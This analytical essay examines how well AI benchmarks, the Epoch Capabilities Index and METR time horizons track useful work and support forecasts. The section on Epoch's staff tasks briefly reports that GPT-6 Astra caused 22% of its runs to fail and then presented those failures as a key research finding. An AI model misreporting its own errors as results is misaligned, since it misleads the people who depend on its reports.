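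They prove that if a metric has an upper limit and more compute never lowers the score, the gap always closes in the long run, because both models' scores approach the same limit. Without a limit, and under some smoothness conditions, the gap closes only if the metric grows more slowly than the logarithm of the logarithm of compute. An average of percentages on fixed tests has a limit, but ECI does not. Ho and colleagues found that ECI rises roughly in line with the logarithm of training compute, which is fast enough for the gap to keep growing.

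The right measure depends on its use. If a model becomes dangerous once it can reliably help with a particular attack, the relevant measure is success on that task, and cheaper models will eventually reach the same level. If the harm grows with the length or number of attacks, the frontier model may stay ahead. But the proofs concern the long run, and a gap that eventually closes can widen for years first.

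### What survives a change of scale

The best reply to Lewis is that temperature scales also depend on convention. In the discussion under *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, one reader points out that thermometers based on different physical effects agree exactly only at the points where their makers calibrate them to match. Scientists keep a scale if it helps predict things they care about.

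ECI has some support of this kind. When Epoch launched it, 5 points corresponded to roughly one doubling of METR's time horizon. Opus 4.6 scored 5 points higher than Opus 4.5, and its time horizon was about 1.3 doublings longer, so the two metrics largely agree when the horizon is on a logarithmic scale. It is therefore reasonable to say that progress in ECI points has sped up. But both metrics rely heavily on similar kinds of tasks, so their agreement doesn't show that progress in general capability has sped up.

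Other claims depend only on the order of the models, which stretching the scale doesn't change. For example, GPT-5 is more capable than GPT-4 on any version of ECI. The order is less certain when scores are close. Claude Fable 5 leads GPT-5.5 Pro by 0.8 points, but each score has an uncertainty range about 6 points wide.

Delays between models also remain meaningful, because they are measured in months rather than index points. DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open-weight model from April 2026, scored above the best model of June 2025 and below GPT-5, released that August. By ECI's central estimates, it was between eight and eleven months behind the frontier. The compute needed to match an earlier model remains meaningful for the same reason. Ho and colleagues estimated directly that this compute falls by a median factor of about 10 a year, but the estimates ranged from 2 to 400.

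In the example of the two developers, the fixed-budget model falls further behind when the gap is measured as a delay. It takes two periods to reach the error rate that the frontier model reached in one, and four periods to reach the rate that the frontier model reached in two. The delay grows from one period to two, even while the fixed-budget model's success rate on the ten-step task catches up.

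## Benchmark scores compared with real work

ECI and the time horizon both come from tests, so their agreement can't show whether a model with a higher score gets more useful work done. That requires evidence from real work, such as how long people take to finish tasks with and without AI, or whether the people who need the work accept it.

### Timing programmers

METR ran the best-known trial in early 2025. Sixteen experienced developers listed 246 tasks from their own open-source projects, most of them an hour or two long, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on each one. Tasks took 19% longer with AI. The slowdown surprised METR and other experts because the best models of the time could solve 40 to 52% of SWE-bench Verified without help. METR (2025) worried that people would conclude that AI tools were useless, even though METR had just shown that models could complete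 tasks that take people one to two hours.

The result is now out of date, and METR hasn't been able to replace it with an equally reliable one. In August 2025 it began a second trial with newer tools, 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) gives these estimates.

| Developers | Change in time per task with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| The original 16, early 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
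| Ten of the original 16, second trial | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| 47 new developers, second trial | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Both new estimates point to a speedup, though neither is statistically distinguishable from zero. METR thinks they probably understate it. More developers declined to take part because they would have had to do half their tasks without AI, and METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour. Of the developers surveyed, 30 to 50% said they had left out some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One developer avoided tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 hours without.

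Suppose AI saves 4% of the time on tasks that developers submit and 50% on tasks they hold back. If they hold back a third of their work, AI saves them about 19% overall, but the trial would measure only 4%. Task times had also become harder to measure, because developers often worked on something else while an agent ran.

In February 2026 METR therefore said it would change the design. It is considering shorter and better-paid experiments, tasks that METR chooses itself, and trials in which each developer uses AI for all of their tasks or none of them. The last option would stop developers from holding back particular tasks, but people who dislike working without AI would be even less likely to sign up.

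Later estimates vary widely with the method. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026) starts from an overall speedup of 6% in METR's data and finds effects of 5 to 25% depending on the task and developer. A version deliberately biased toward high values gave 20%. When METR surveyed 349 technical workers in early 2026, the median respondent reported working three times as fast, but put the gain in the value of the work at 1.4 to 2 times.

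METR's first trial had already shown that such self-reports can be unreliable, and they can also be ambiguous. Reports of a fourfold productivity gain at Anthropic could mean that AI helps as much as if every employee worked four times as fast at everything, including meetings and thinking. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* calls a gain of that kind very unlikely.

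### Would a maintainer accept the code?

A project's maintainers wouldn't necessarily merge code that passes the tests in SWE-bench Verified. METR (2026) asked four maintainers from three of the benchmark's projects to review 296 patches (proposed code changes) by five models, the newest of which was Claude Sonnet 4.5. The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written patches that the projects had already merged. They didn't know which patches came from AI.

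The maintainers approved only 68% of the human patches, which shows how much these judgments vary. METR therefore divided each model's approval rate by 0.68, so a 34% rate becomes 50%. On average, the adjusted rate was 24 percentage points below the test score. METR's figures imply that the models passed the tests on a little under 60% of the tasks, and that maintainers would have merged their patches for about 23% of the tasks, or a third after the adjustment.

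Some of the rejected patches didn't fix the bug or broke other code. Others worked but were verbose or ignored the project's conventions. Between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4, the benchmark score rose, but the share of patches that maintainers would merge hardly did. Many more of the rejected patches from Opus 4 passed the tests and fell short only on code quality.

The evidence that the gap is growing is much weaker. Approval rose more slowly than test scores, by 9.6 points a year, with a standard error of 5.5. When METR counted only models that were the best available at their release, the difference fell to 4.1 points with a standard error of 12.1, which is no evidence of a trend.

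Each model had a single attempt, whereas a human developer can revise a patch after a reviewer's comments, which put the models at a disadvantage. METR also told maintainers to ignore missing tests, which helped the models. METR doesn't claim that the models couldn't write acceptable patches, and thinks better prompting could fix many of the problems. The models are more than a year old, so the 24-point gap may not apply to current ones.

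The choice of standard matters outside programming as well. Fortune (2026) describes an MIT study that scored AI work from 1 to 9. In late 2025, models reached a 7, meaning usable without edits, on about 65% of tasks. Their chance of reaching a 9, meaning "superior" work, never exceeded 50%, however much time they had. A company that needs only usable work and one that needs superior work could therefore reach opposite conclusions about the same model.

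### Epoch's own jobs

Epoch AI has also tried to automate its own staff's work. Stewart reports that in October 2026 it gave six models 11 tasks, ranging from designing graphics to drafting short research articles. According to *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), each task has a rubric of requirements that Epoch would set for an employee, and a model's score is the share of them that its work meets. A score of 100% would mean that Epoch could hand the task over to the model.

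Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra shared first place with 65%. In November, Hong (2026) tested their successors in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, again with hand grading. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 17 points higher, although their ECI scores are roughly equal. None of the six models met the employee standard on any task, but two Claude models reached the level of a contractor at analyzing a data center.

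An employee's work has to meet every requirement, so a model that averages 82% can still be far from doing the job. If a task had ten requirements and a model had an independent 82% chance of meeting each one, it would meet all ten in 14% of attempts. With a 65% chance for each, it would meet all ten in about 1%. Real requirements aren't independent, and some are much harder than others. Hong and colleagues found that models could suggest promising research directions but struggled to turn them into workable experiments.

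In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the token budget so low that 22% of the runs couldn't return an answer. It then reported these failures as a key finding about the models it was testing. A benchmark that supplies a working experiment and checks only the final answer would miss this weakness.

The 17-point difference is probably not all noise, but a test of this size can't measure it precisely. If the difference between two models varies from task to task with a standard deviation of 25 points, its average over 11 tasks has a standard error of 7.5 points. Two models that tie on ECI can also have opposite strengths. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives GPT-6 Astra an overall score of 166 and Fable 5.1 a score of 164, but on software engineering alone Fable 5.1 leads by 167 to 164. A company choosing between them should care more about how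 they perform on its own kind of work than about two points on the index.

The finding that no model passed any task is weaker than it sounds, because Epoch removes tasks that models have mastered. It dropped a simple chart-making task once Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable chart on the first try, and now partly automates that step in its daily work. If Epoch keeps removing mastered tasks, models will always fail most of those that remain. To show progress, it would also have to publish the number of tasks it has removed.

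### Task horizons inside OpenAI and Google

AI companies can see how their own staff's requests to AI turn out, without designing a test. Naam compared such data from OpenAI and Google with METR time horizons converted from models' ECI scores. At an 80% success rate, the converted horizons were 33 times as long as the horizon in OpenAI's data and 41 times as long as the one in Google's.

The multiples depend heavily on which benchmark horizon is used. When Naam used the estimated frontier for September 1 instead of matching the models, the benchmark horizon was 26.7 hours, 133 times OpenAI's internal figure and 177 times Google's. Those multiples imply internal horizons of about 12 minutes for OpenAI and 9 minutes for Google. If the first comparison used the same internal figures, its matched models had benchmark horizons of 6 to 7 hours.

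METR's own measurements suggest a smaller gap. The 27 hours that Kinniment and colleagues reported in November is a 50% horizon. Under METR's formula, with a β of 0.6, which roughly fitted Claude Opus 4.6, the equivalent 80% horizon is 2.7 hours, about 13 times OpenAI's 12 minutes.

OpenAI's results for longer tasks lead to a similar estimate. According to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), agents completed 46% of the delegated research tasks that take people two to four hours. By the same formula, OpenAI's internal 50% horizon would be a little over two hours, or about a twelfth of METR's 27 hours. The comparison is rough because METR's best model may not be the one OpenAI's staff used, but it fits a gap of around tenfold better than one of 33-fold or 133-fold.

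Even a tenfold gap is between figures that were measured differently. Naam takes the internal figures from OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), published in November. It follows up *Research acceleration* (2026), published in September, which describes how the company measured success earlier in the year. The tasks were whatever people in its research organization asked coding agents to do. An AI classifier judged the outcomes, and the company left out uncertain ones. Task length was an estimate of how long a person would take. METR instead uses fixed tasks, mostly graded by software, and measured human times where it has them.

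Several of these differences make the internal horizon shorter. Critics have pointed out to Naam that real requests can be vague and that some are impossible. Suppose 10% of requests would fail whatever the model did. With a β of 0.6, this would cut the 80% horizon by more than two thirds, but the 50% horizon by less than a third. If 20% were certain to fail, no model could have an 80% horizon at all. METR's timings also come from people who are new to a project, so a job that OpenAI's staff would finish in an hour might count as a longer task on METR's scale.

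By contrast, a success rate that includes tasks done with human help overstates what agents can do by themselves. In OpenAI's September data, people had intervened at least once in over half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours, whereas METR's models work alone. The 46% reported in November appears to be stricter, because *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) describes those tasks as finished without human help.

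The average success rate also depends on the mix of work. Udinmwen reports that agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but only 25% of complex coding tasks for inference, the software that runs finished models. If staff asked for equal numbers of both, the average would be 52%. With three checks for every coding task, it would be over 65%, with no change in the model.

This also weakens Naam's claim that the gap grew between June and October. OpenAI found that its researchers were delegating longer and higher-level tasks over time. If the tasks within each length band also got harder, success rates could stall while the models improved.

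The closest evidence in Google's own documents concerns research as a whole. *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), a safety report, finds no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research and development, and says that humans remain involved even where AI automates some components. That fits a short horizon, but also a long one if experiments had to wait for chips or for people's decisions. The similarity between 33 and 41 is therefore weak support for either number, unless both companies count tasks and successes in the same way.

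Naam's quantities aren't comparable enough to give a meaningful multiple, but he is right that a benchmark horizon of 27 hours doesn't mean a company can hand over 27-hour jobs. OpenAI said in September that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that can do well-defined tasks that take a skilled researcher a few days. That claim is consistent with an 80% horizon of 12 minutes, because the intern works under human direction and OpenAI didn't promise that it would succeed 80% of the time.

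### Counting code

The share of code that AI writes has become a headline metric. Anthropic reported in an October 2026 securities filing that Claude wrote over 90% of the company's code contributions in September. This share is a poor measure of how much more the company gets done. At 90%, the company could be producing the same amount of code as before, with engineers writing a tenth of it, or engineers could be writing as much as before while Claude adds nine times that amount.

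The filing also put daily code per engineer in the third quarter at over 45 times the 2024 level. If people wrote 10% of that code, each would be writing 4.5 times as much as the average engineer did in 2024. Handwritten code would only match its 2024 level if Claude's share were about 98%, which is consistent with the reported "over 90%". Neither number measures how many of the extra lines were useful.

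Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, and downloads didn't rise to match. If coding activity rose by the full 180%, releases per unit of activity fell by more than half.

Bottlenecks could explain this without any fault in the code. Suppose coding takes up a fraction s of the work behind a release, AI makes it 2.8 times as fast, and the rest takes as long as before. The number of releases then grows by a factor of

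1 / (1 − s + s/2.8).

This equals 1.3 when s is about 0.36. So one would expect a 30% rise if coding had been a little over a third of the work and nobody had sped up the planning, testing and review. But bottlenecks don't explain why downloads lagged. Some of the extra software may have been less useful, or people may not have needed more of it.

OpenAI acknowledges that the amount of code is easy to measure but hard to interpret, because nobody knows how it relates to research progress. By mid-August, its research organization ran 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday, and the median researcher used more than $600 worth of computation a day at customer prices. Udinmwen puts the highest daily bills in November at up to $23,000. These figures measure what OpenAI puts into its research, much as parameter count measures what goes into a model. An agent that spends eight hours on a failed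 attempt still counts as a full agent-workday.

The number of experiments per researcher is closer to an output, and it reached a record in August. But OpenAI notes that its supply of computing power had also grown considerably, so AI agents can't account for the whole rise. It also expects the hardest tasks to automate to take up a growing share of researchers' time. If so, the amount of code could keep rising quickly while research speeds up much less.

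### Telling the causes apart

A gap between benchmark scores and useful work means the scores have stopped tracking capability only if the model lacks an ability that people took the scores to show. Slow organizations can also cause a gap, even when the model's work is faultless. In that case, finished code should accumulate while waiting for review, and releases should catch up with the code being written once companies speed up the steps that follow. If releases catch up but downloads stay flat, the problem is what people are using AI to build.

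Different standards of success are easier to investigate because researchers can vary the standard. In its merge check, METR counted a patch as a success if maintainers considered it more than 80% of the way to being mergeable, and the models' results were still only about half their test scores. Fussiness over final details therefore can't explain most of that gap. A good next step would be to give the models each project's style guide and a round of review comments. If approval then rose to the human rate, the original gap would have come from the test conditions rather than a lack of skill.

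Epoch's staff tasks give the best evidence about skills that benchmarks don't test. GPT-6 Astra misjudged its own failed runs within a single task, so delays elsewhere in the organization can't explain the error. This error doesn't show whether models are improving more slowly at such judgment than at benchmark questions. To find out, Epoch would have to give the same tasks to several generations of models.

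The choice of tasks can make AI look more or less useful than it is. METR's second trial lost many of the tasks on which AI helps most, which made AI look less useful. Benchmark designers prefer tasks that a program can grade, which probably makes AI look more useful. At OpenAI, researchers choose what to delegate, and they may delegate easy work to save time or hard work because they are stuck. A company could remove this uncertainty by drawing tasks at random from all its staff's work, including work that nobody had thought of giving to AI, and having the people who need each result decide whether to accept it.

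## Forecasts that relied on a metric

A forecast that uses a metric contains two claims. One is that the metric will reach a certain value by a certain date, and the other is that a certain ability will exist once it does. If the score rises faster or slower than expected, the forecaster has misjudged the pace of progress, but the score may still mean what it always did. A failed forecast shows that the metric has stopped tracking the ability only if the score reaches the predicted value and the ability is still missing or appeared long before.

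With time horizons growing about tenfold a year, *METR Time Horizons*, a 2026 forum post, described three possibilities: growth would slow in 2026 or 2027, artificial general intelligence would arrive in the late 2020s, or models would saturate METR's and Epoch's tests without reaching general intelligence. The author expected a slowdown, which METR's November figures don't show. That would be a mistake about the pace of growth, whereas the third outcome would mean the tests had stopped tracking the underlying capability.

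### Cotra's compute forecast

In July 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, tried to work out when developers could afford to train "transformative" AI, meaning AI with an impact at least as large as that of the Industrial Revolution. Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, gave most weight to comparisons with the human brain. She assumed a model that performs about 10^16 FLOP per second of experience, ten times her estimate for the brain, and has about 300 trillion parameters, slightly fewer than the brain has synapses. Its training compute would be

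training FLOP = F × H × K × P^α,

where F is the FLOP per second of experience, P is the number of parameters, and K × P^α is the number of training examples. H is the seconds of experience the model needs before it gets useful feedback. (Cotra called this the effective horizon length, but it isn't METR's time horizon.) Learning grammar might need feedback on every word, while learning to plan a long project might need years of experience per example. With 22 trillion examples, a reader's figure for the report's median, an H of 32 seconds gives about 7 × 10^30 FLOP and an H of one year gives 7 × 10^36. H was Cotra's biggest source of uncertainty, and her central estimates ran from 10^31 to 10^38 FLOP. She put the chance of transformative AI at 15% by 2036 and 50% by about 2050.

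In Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, Scott Alexander compared Cotra's forecast with what happened. She was close on spending and the price of computing. But effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by improvements in algorithms, grew 10.7-fold a year instead of the 3.6-fold she assumed. A ten-billion-fold increase takes 18 years at her rate and less than ten at the actual rate. When John Crox put the measured growth rates into a 2023 version of the model, its date for artificial general intelligence moved from 2043 to 2030.

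Most of the error came from the estimate of algorithmic progress. Cotra relied mainly on one study, which found that the compute needed to match AlexNet on ImageNet had halved every 16 months. She suspected that researchers make faster progress on a narrow benchmark than they would on a transformative task, so she assumed a halving time of 30 months. The measured rate for frontier AI implies less than eight months. Her worry about narrow benchmarks was reasonable, but matching AlexNet had become an easy task with few savings left to find. She had warned readers that she spent less time on algorithms than on any other main part of the model.

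Cotra's own explanation, in her August 2022 *Two year update on my personal AI timelines*, mostly concerned the other claim, about what AI would need to be able to do. She had pictured a system that could do almost everything remote workers do. She now thought automating most AI research would be enough, and that models could learn to do it from short examples. She had also underestimated by a factor of nearly ten how much computation a dollar bought in 2020. She moved her median to about 2040.

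Cotra's forecast doesn't show that compute had stopped tracking capability, because nobody has yet tested whether 10^31 FLOP, the low end of Cotra's range, is enough. Starting from GPT-3's 3 × 10^23 FLOP, six years of 10.7-fold annual growth gives about 5 × 10^29, a twentieth of that amount. The evidence against compute as a measure came from comparing models such as GPT-4.5 and GPT-5.

### Four benchmarks in one year

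The benchmark results that helped change Cotra's mind came from a contest. In August 2021, the research group of machine-learning professor Jacob Steinhardt offered prizes on the platform Hypermind for predicting the best scores on four benchmarks as of June 30, 2022.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | competition mathematics | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU | exams in 57 subjects | 57.1% | 67.5% |
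| Something Something v2 | recognizing actions in videos | 73.0% | 75.3% |
| CIFAR-10, adversarial | recognizing images altered to fool the model | 70.4% | 66.6% |

The best score on MATH had been 6.9%, so forecasters expected it to rise by about 6 points, but it rose by 43. They hadn't expected models to pass 50% until 2025. The results for MATH and MMLU were both outside the forecasters' 90% intervals.

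Steinhardt considered whether the forecasters had done a poor job. The prizes averaged only about $20 per question for each person, and Hypermind limited the width of the intervals they could enter. But he had also paid Samotsvety, a group with a good forecasting record, about $2,500 for an unrestricted forecast of MATH scores in 2026. The 2022 result was already at about the 75th percentile of that forecast. In *AI forecasting two years in* (2023), he reports that he and the experts he talked to had also underestimated progress.

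A better explanation, from one reader, is that researchers had tried only a few models on MATH when the forecasters made their predictions, so the low scores were weak evidence of how hard the test would be for the next models. On LAMBADA, an older language benchmark, the best score had risen from 7.3% to 49% within a year of the benchmark's release.

The forecasters misjudged how quickly MATH scores would rise. The questions covered only scores, so no outcome could have shown whether MATH still measured mathematical ability. Steinhardt wrote in 2021 that a model solving half the problems would impress him, but he didn't name anything else such a model should be able to do.

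### AI 2027

Eli Lifland, whose MATH forecast had also been far too low, later co-wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025. In it, AI automates coding in early 2027 and becomes superhuman at every mental task within about a year. AI 2027's *Timelines Forecast* estimated when the leading company would have a "superhuman coder", able to do any coding task its best engineer can do, but much faster and more cheaply. One of the forecast's two methods extrapolated METR's time horizon to the length such a coder would need.

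Forecasting from time horizons requires a growth curve and a threshold, which Lifland calls the metric's two biggest limits in AXRP's *50* (2026), a podcast interview. He originally gave 45% weight to exponential growth, 45% to superexponential growth, in which each doubling takes less time than the one before, and 10% to something slower. His newer model gives superexponential growth 90%. He reasons that an AI better than the best humans at every task would succeed at tasks of almost any length, so its horizon would be infinite, and an exponential curve never reaches infinity.

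The actual model uses effective compute, but a simplified version in calendar time shows how much the choice matters. The table starts from Claude Opus 4.6's 80% horizon of about 70 minutes, assumes the next doubling takes four months, and counts a year of work as 2,000 hours.

| Length of each doubling compared with the last | Months to a one-year horizon | Months to a three-year horizon | Months to an infinite horizon |
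|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 43 | 49 | never |
| 90% | 27 | 29 | 40 |
| 80% | 18 | 19 | 20 |

Tripling the required horizon adds at most six months to the forecast, while changing the shape of the curve can remove more than two years. Past data can't determine the shape, so Lifland set it partly by intuition. He thinks a model needs fewer new skills to go from 100-year to 500-year tasks than from one-minute to five-minute tasks. But Nguyen and Fithian found that difficulty hardly rose between 2 and 30 minutes, so some of the early doublings may have been easy too.

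The project later switched to a slightly easier milestone, the Automated Coder, which is reached when an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. According to AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), lead author Daniel Kokotajlo's median for it moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in about three months, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. Both now assumed that time horizons would double faster. Kokotajlo also cut the required 80% horizon from three years to one because Opus 4.6 had impressed him, and he had decided that a one-year horizon reflected more capability than he had thought.

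Later in the year, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) conceded that the method had "huge weaknesses", and that perhaps no finite horizon corresponds to an Automated Coder. If so, no horizon, however long, would count against the forecast. The team added two other methods, one based on AI companies' revenue and one on coding uplift, which is how many times faster engineers work with AI. The simple version of the uplift method assumes uplift minus one grows exponentially. Kokotajlo estimated an uplift of 2 at the time, a doubling time of five months, and an uplift of 20 for an Automated Coder. Uplift minus one would therefore have to grow from 1 to 19, which takes a little over four doublings, or about 21 months.

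Uplift is closer to what the forecast is about, but harder to measure. The same calculation gives 33 months with a starting uplift of 1.2, the high end of the figures the team took from METR's trial, and 13 months with a starting uplift of 4, the average in a survey of Anthropic's staff. Kokotajlo was struck that all three methods gave him roughly the same date, but he had guessed the inputs to all three, and the team admits that its existing views may have influenced such guesses.

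So far the scenario's main error has also been its pace. The team estimates that events have moved at 70 to 90% of the speed in *AI 2027*. At 75%, the Automated Coder would arrive in mid-2027, so the claim about what it would lead to is still untested.

### Cotra's 24 hours

On January 14, 2026, Cotra predicted on her blog, Planned Obsolescence, that the longest 50% time horizon METR reported by the end of the year would be 24 hours, with 20th and 80th percentiles of about 15 and 40 hours. The record was then just under five hours, and extrapolating the long-run trend gave a little under 20 hours by year-end.

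Seven weeks later, METR had estimated Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 12 hours. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) called her forecast much too conservative. She didn't take the 12-hour estimate literally, since METR's interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. But the suite had 19 software engineering tasks longer than eight hours, and the model had solved 14 of them at least some of the time. Cotra, who worked at METR by then, guessed that the true figure would pass 100 hours by December, if METR could still measure it.

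The January median has so far predicted the published number better than the March correction. METR's longest measured horizon in November was 27 hours, although on new tasks. But in March she also cited AI agents that had already written a web browser and a C compiler and ported a large game, each of which would take a person weeks or months. These projects had unusually exact specifications, and the results were imperfect. Still, for one kind of work, agents had shown an ability that people would have expected at a horizon of hundreds of hours, when the measured horizon was about 12. None of the other three forecasts produced evidence this close to showing that the metric had stopped tracking the capability.

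Cotra suggests that the concept itself may weaken at this length. Several people can't usefully split an hour of debugging, because each step depends on the last. A day's work on a simple game is also hard to divide, because the parts keep affecting one another. But a month-long project divides fairly well, and teams nearly always split up projects that need years of work. Few year-long projects are therefore a single task in the way that an hour spent fixing one bug is. She compares such projects to a school test with a hundred questions, which is really a hundred half-minute tasks.

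If that is right, agents that can reliably do 80-hour tasks could make progress on projects of any size, with some agents dividing up the work and others doing it. Suppose a 400-hour project splits into ten 40-hour pieces, and an agent has a 50% chance of completing each one. With one attempt per piece, it would finish all ten about 0.1% of the time. If a manager can spot each failure and allow up to five independent attempts per piece, the chance rises to 73%. The horizon would rise from 40 hours to over 400 without any improvement in the agent. In METR's data, attempts are far from independent, so the real gain would be smaller.

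Cotra doubts this will fully work. People on a project benefit from understanding the whole of it, and dividing a six-month project cleanly enough for workers who lack that understanding might take two months. One of her colleagues proposes measuring a task by how long a large team would need to finish it. For METR's existing tasks, team time and solo time are about the same, but on longer projects solo time could rise sharply while team time rises slowly.

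The example also depends on the manager recognizing failures. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* predicts that by the end of 2026, 50%-reliability time horizons will be years to decades on software tasks that are easy to check and need few new ideas. Its forecast for 90% reliability on the same kind of task is hours or days.

### When the question breaks

Forecasting platforms need questions that someone can settle on a fixed date. Benchmarks seem ideal for this, but there may be no new score to use if the designers retire the benchmark before that date. If they revise it, the old and new scores measure different things. If models saturate it, forecasters who disagreed about AI can all have predicted the score correctly.

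FrontierMath caused several of these problems. In a late 2024 survey, the forecasting site AI Digest asked for the best FrontierMath score by the end of 2025. Halfway through the forecast period, Epoch added Tier 4, so "FrontierMath" no longer referred to a single set of math problems. OpenAI also reported a score of 32% from its own testing. On the prediction market *What will be the best performance on FrontierMath by December 31st 2025?*, one trader argued that companies' internal results shouldn't count because companies have a strong incentive to inflate them, and another argued that OpenAI's score clearly should count. AI Digest would decide, so a trader could judge the models correctly and still lose money.

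The 2026 audit created a further problem for open forecasts. In January, Cotra had expected a score of about 80% on the first three tiers by December, but the errors Epoch later found could have kept even a perfect solver well below 80% on the old version of the benchmark.

Scores can also be incomplete. *How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far* (2025) had to read the leading RE-Bench result off a graph that covered five of the benchmark's seven tasks. The timing of a score matters too, since the 50.3% on MATH came out on the day Steinhardt's forecasting question closed.

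### What forecasters changed

Forecasters now use several measures at once, and Cotra's 2025 forecasts show why. She overestimated progress on nearly every benchmark in the AI Digest survey but underestimated the combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, predicting about $17 billion when the survey's figure was $30.5 billion. Someone following only the benchmarks would have thought AI was progressing more slowly than expected. For 2026 she forecast revenue, public opinion and the Epoch Capabilities Index alongside the time horizon. Her median forecast for the index was 169, and GPT-6 Astra has since reached 166.

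Cotra also forecast specific events. In January she named five tasks that AI would probably manage by the end of the year and five harder ones it probably wouldn't. Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) scored them in August. AI systems had earned perfect marks at the International Mathematical Olympiad and finished a Pokémon game, but nobody had seen one organize a wedding. Overall, she thought milestones were arriving 30 to 50% faster than she had predicted.

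Such questions have no benchmark ceiling, but people can still dispute their wording. Cotra had doubted that AI could write a publishable mathematics paper from scratch. By August AI had settled more than a dozen open questions, but several people told her that it couldn't explain the results well enough to write the paper. She also couldn't tell whether an agent could organize a child's birthday party, since nobody may have bothered to set one up to try. The tasks she chose were easy to specify, which probably favored AI.

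Forecasters also need wider intervals near a metric's ceiling. Cotra's middle 60% for December ran from 15 to 40 hours, a factor of 2.7. If METR's error for Opus 4.6 roughly follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the middle 60% for that model spans a factor of about 3. Her interval for ten months of unknown progress was therefore narrower than the measurement error on a single existing model. She had partly allowed for this by saying that at her 80th percentile, the horizon would be too long for METR to measure accurately.

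## Signals that could warn of the next split

When Cotra made her January forecast, the upper end of METR's interval for Claude Opus 4.5 was 4.4 times the estimate. METR was running short of tasks hard enough for the best models, and anyone could have worked this out from the published figures. Other metrics also showed signs of trouble before people stopped relying on them. But a sign is useful only if outsiders can compute it and it appears less often when the metric is working.

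### Wide intervals and bunched scores

On an open-ended scale like the time horizon, one signal is the ratio between the two ends of the interval, which for Claude Opus 4.6 were 5.3 and 66 hours, a factor of 12. Another is how much the result changes when researchers remove a single task. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) quotes an estimate by METR's Joel Becker that one task more or less could have changed the first figure for Opus 4.6 from about 14.5 hours to 8 or 20. At the 89-day doubling time that METR gave in January for models since 2024, the best models would need nearly four months to get from 8 hours to 20. When one task can change the headline figure that much, researchers can no longer tell from the chart whether a new model is ahead of the trend.

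Intervals can also widen for reasons unrelated to the models. When ErnestScribbler added the uncertainty in human task times, which METR had left out, the intervals grew by 14% on the same data. A metric can also remain useful after its intervals widen. In March 2026 Cotra thought her colleagues at METR might struggle to write tasks that could measure the best agents until the end of the year, but in November they published horizons of up to 27 hours on longer tasks.

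On a test with a maximum score, the equivalent sign is a gap between the top models' scores that is small compared with the noise. The saturation index measures this. Lee reports that frontier models have all scored between 88% and 93% on MMLU since 2024, and errors in about 6.5% of the questions put the practical limit near 93%. Close scores far below the limit are weaker evidence, because later models may spread out again, as they did on ARC-AGI.

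### Fresh questions and rival measures

A drop in score from old questions to fresh ones is alarming if it is much larger for one company's models or grows with each generation of models. A drop alone isn't enough for alarm, because the fresh questions may be harder, as the new ImageNet photographs were.

Researchers can also follow two measures that used to rise together, ideally including one that developers have little reason to train for. METR's November update offers such a pair, with tasks that a program can grade and tasks that require judgment. Newsroom America reports that the computer scientist Sayash Kapoor was not surprised that models fell short on the judgment tasks. It would be a warning sign if several generations of models kept improving on the program-graded tasks but improved much less on the judgment tasks. Lower performance on the judgment tasks is not a warning sign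 by itself.

Performance on real work is the most important measure to compare with test scores, and the hardest to use. It can be tracked by how often the people who need a piece of work accept it, across successive models and for the same kinds of task. If acceptance stays flat while test scores rise, that is a warning sign, unless employers have raised their standards or staff have started handing over harder jobs. None of the six models that Hong tested met Epoch's standard for an employee, but a result from one point in time can't show a trend. According to URIBurner's machine-made summary, *Frontier Risk Report (February–March 2026)*, METR's report on early 2026 found a gap between benchmarks and real work consistent with earlier findings. Lee expects the gap to grow as tasks get longer, partly because employers struggle to judge even people's performance on projects lasting months.

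### A falling correlation with nothing wrong

People often calculate the correlation between two measures to check whether they still agree. This can produce a false alarm among frontier models, because a correlation depends on how much the models differ.

Suppose a benchmark score X and another measure Y have a correlation of r across all models. Y then has two parts, one that follows X along a straight line and one that is scatter around the line. If the variance of Y is 1, the first part has a variance of r² and the scatter has a variance of 1 − r². Now suppose a researcher keeps only models with similar values of X, so that the standard deviation of X shrinks to a fraction u of what it was. The variance of the first part falls to r²u², but the scatter stays the same. The new correlation is the square root of the first part's share of the total:

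r' = ru / √(1 − r² + r²u²).

With r = 0.9 and u = 0.3, the numerator is 0.27 and the denominator is √(0.19 + 0.0729) ≈ 0.513, so r' is about 0.53. The table shows how a correlation of 0.9 changes as the range narrows further.

| Spread of X compared with all models | 100% | 50% | 30% | 20% | 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation | 0.90 | 0.72 | 0.53 | 0.38 | 0.20 |

*The Price of Intelligence* reports a correlation of 0.21 between raw accuracy and capability within a narrow band of ability. If that band were a tenth as wide as the full range, an overall correlation of 0.9 would shrink to about 0.21 within it.

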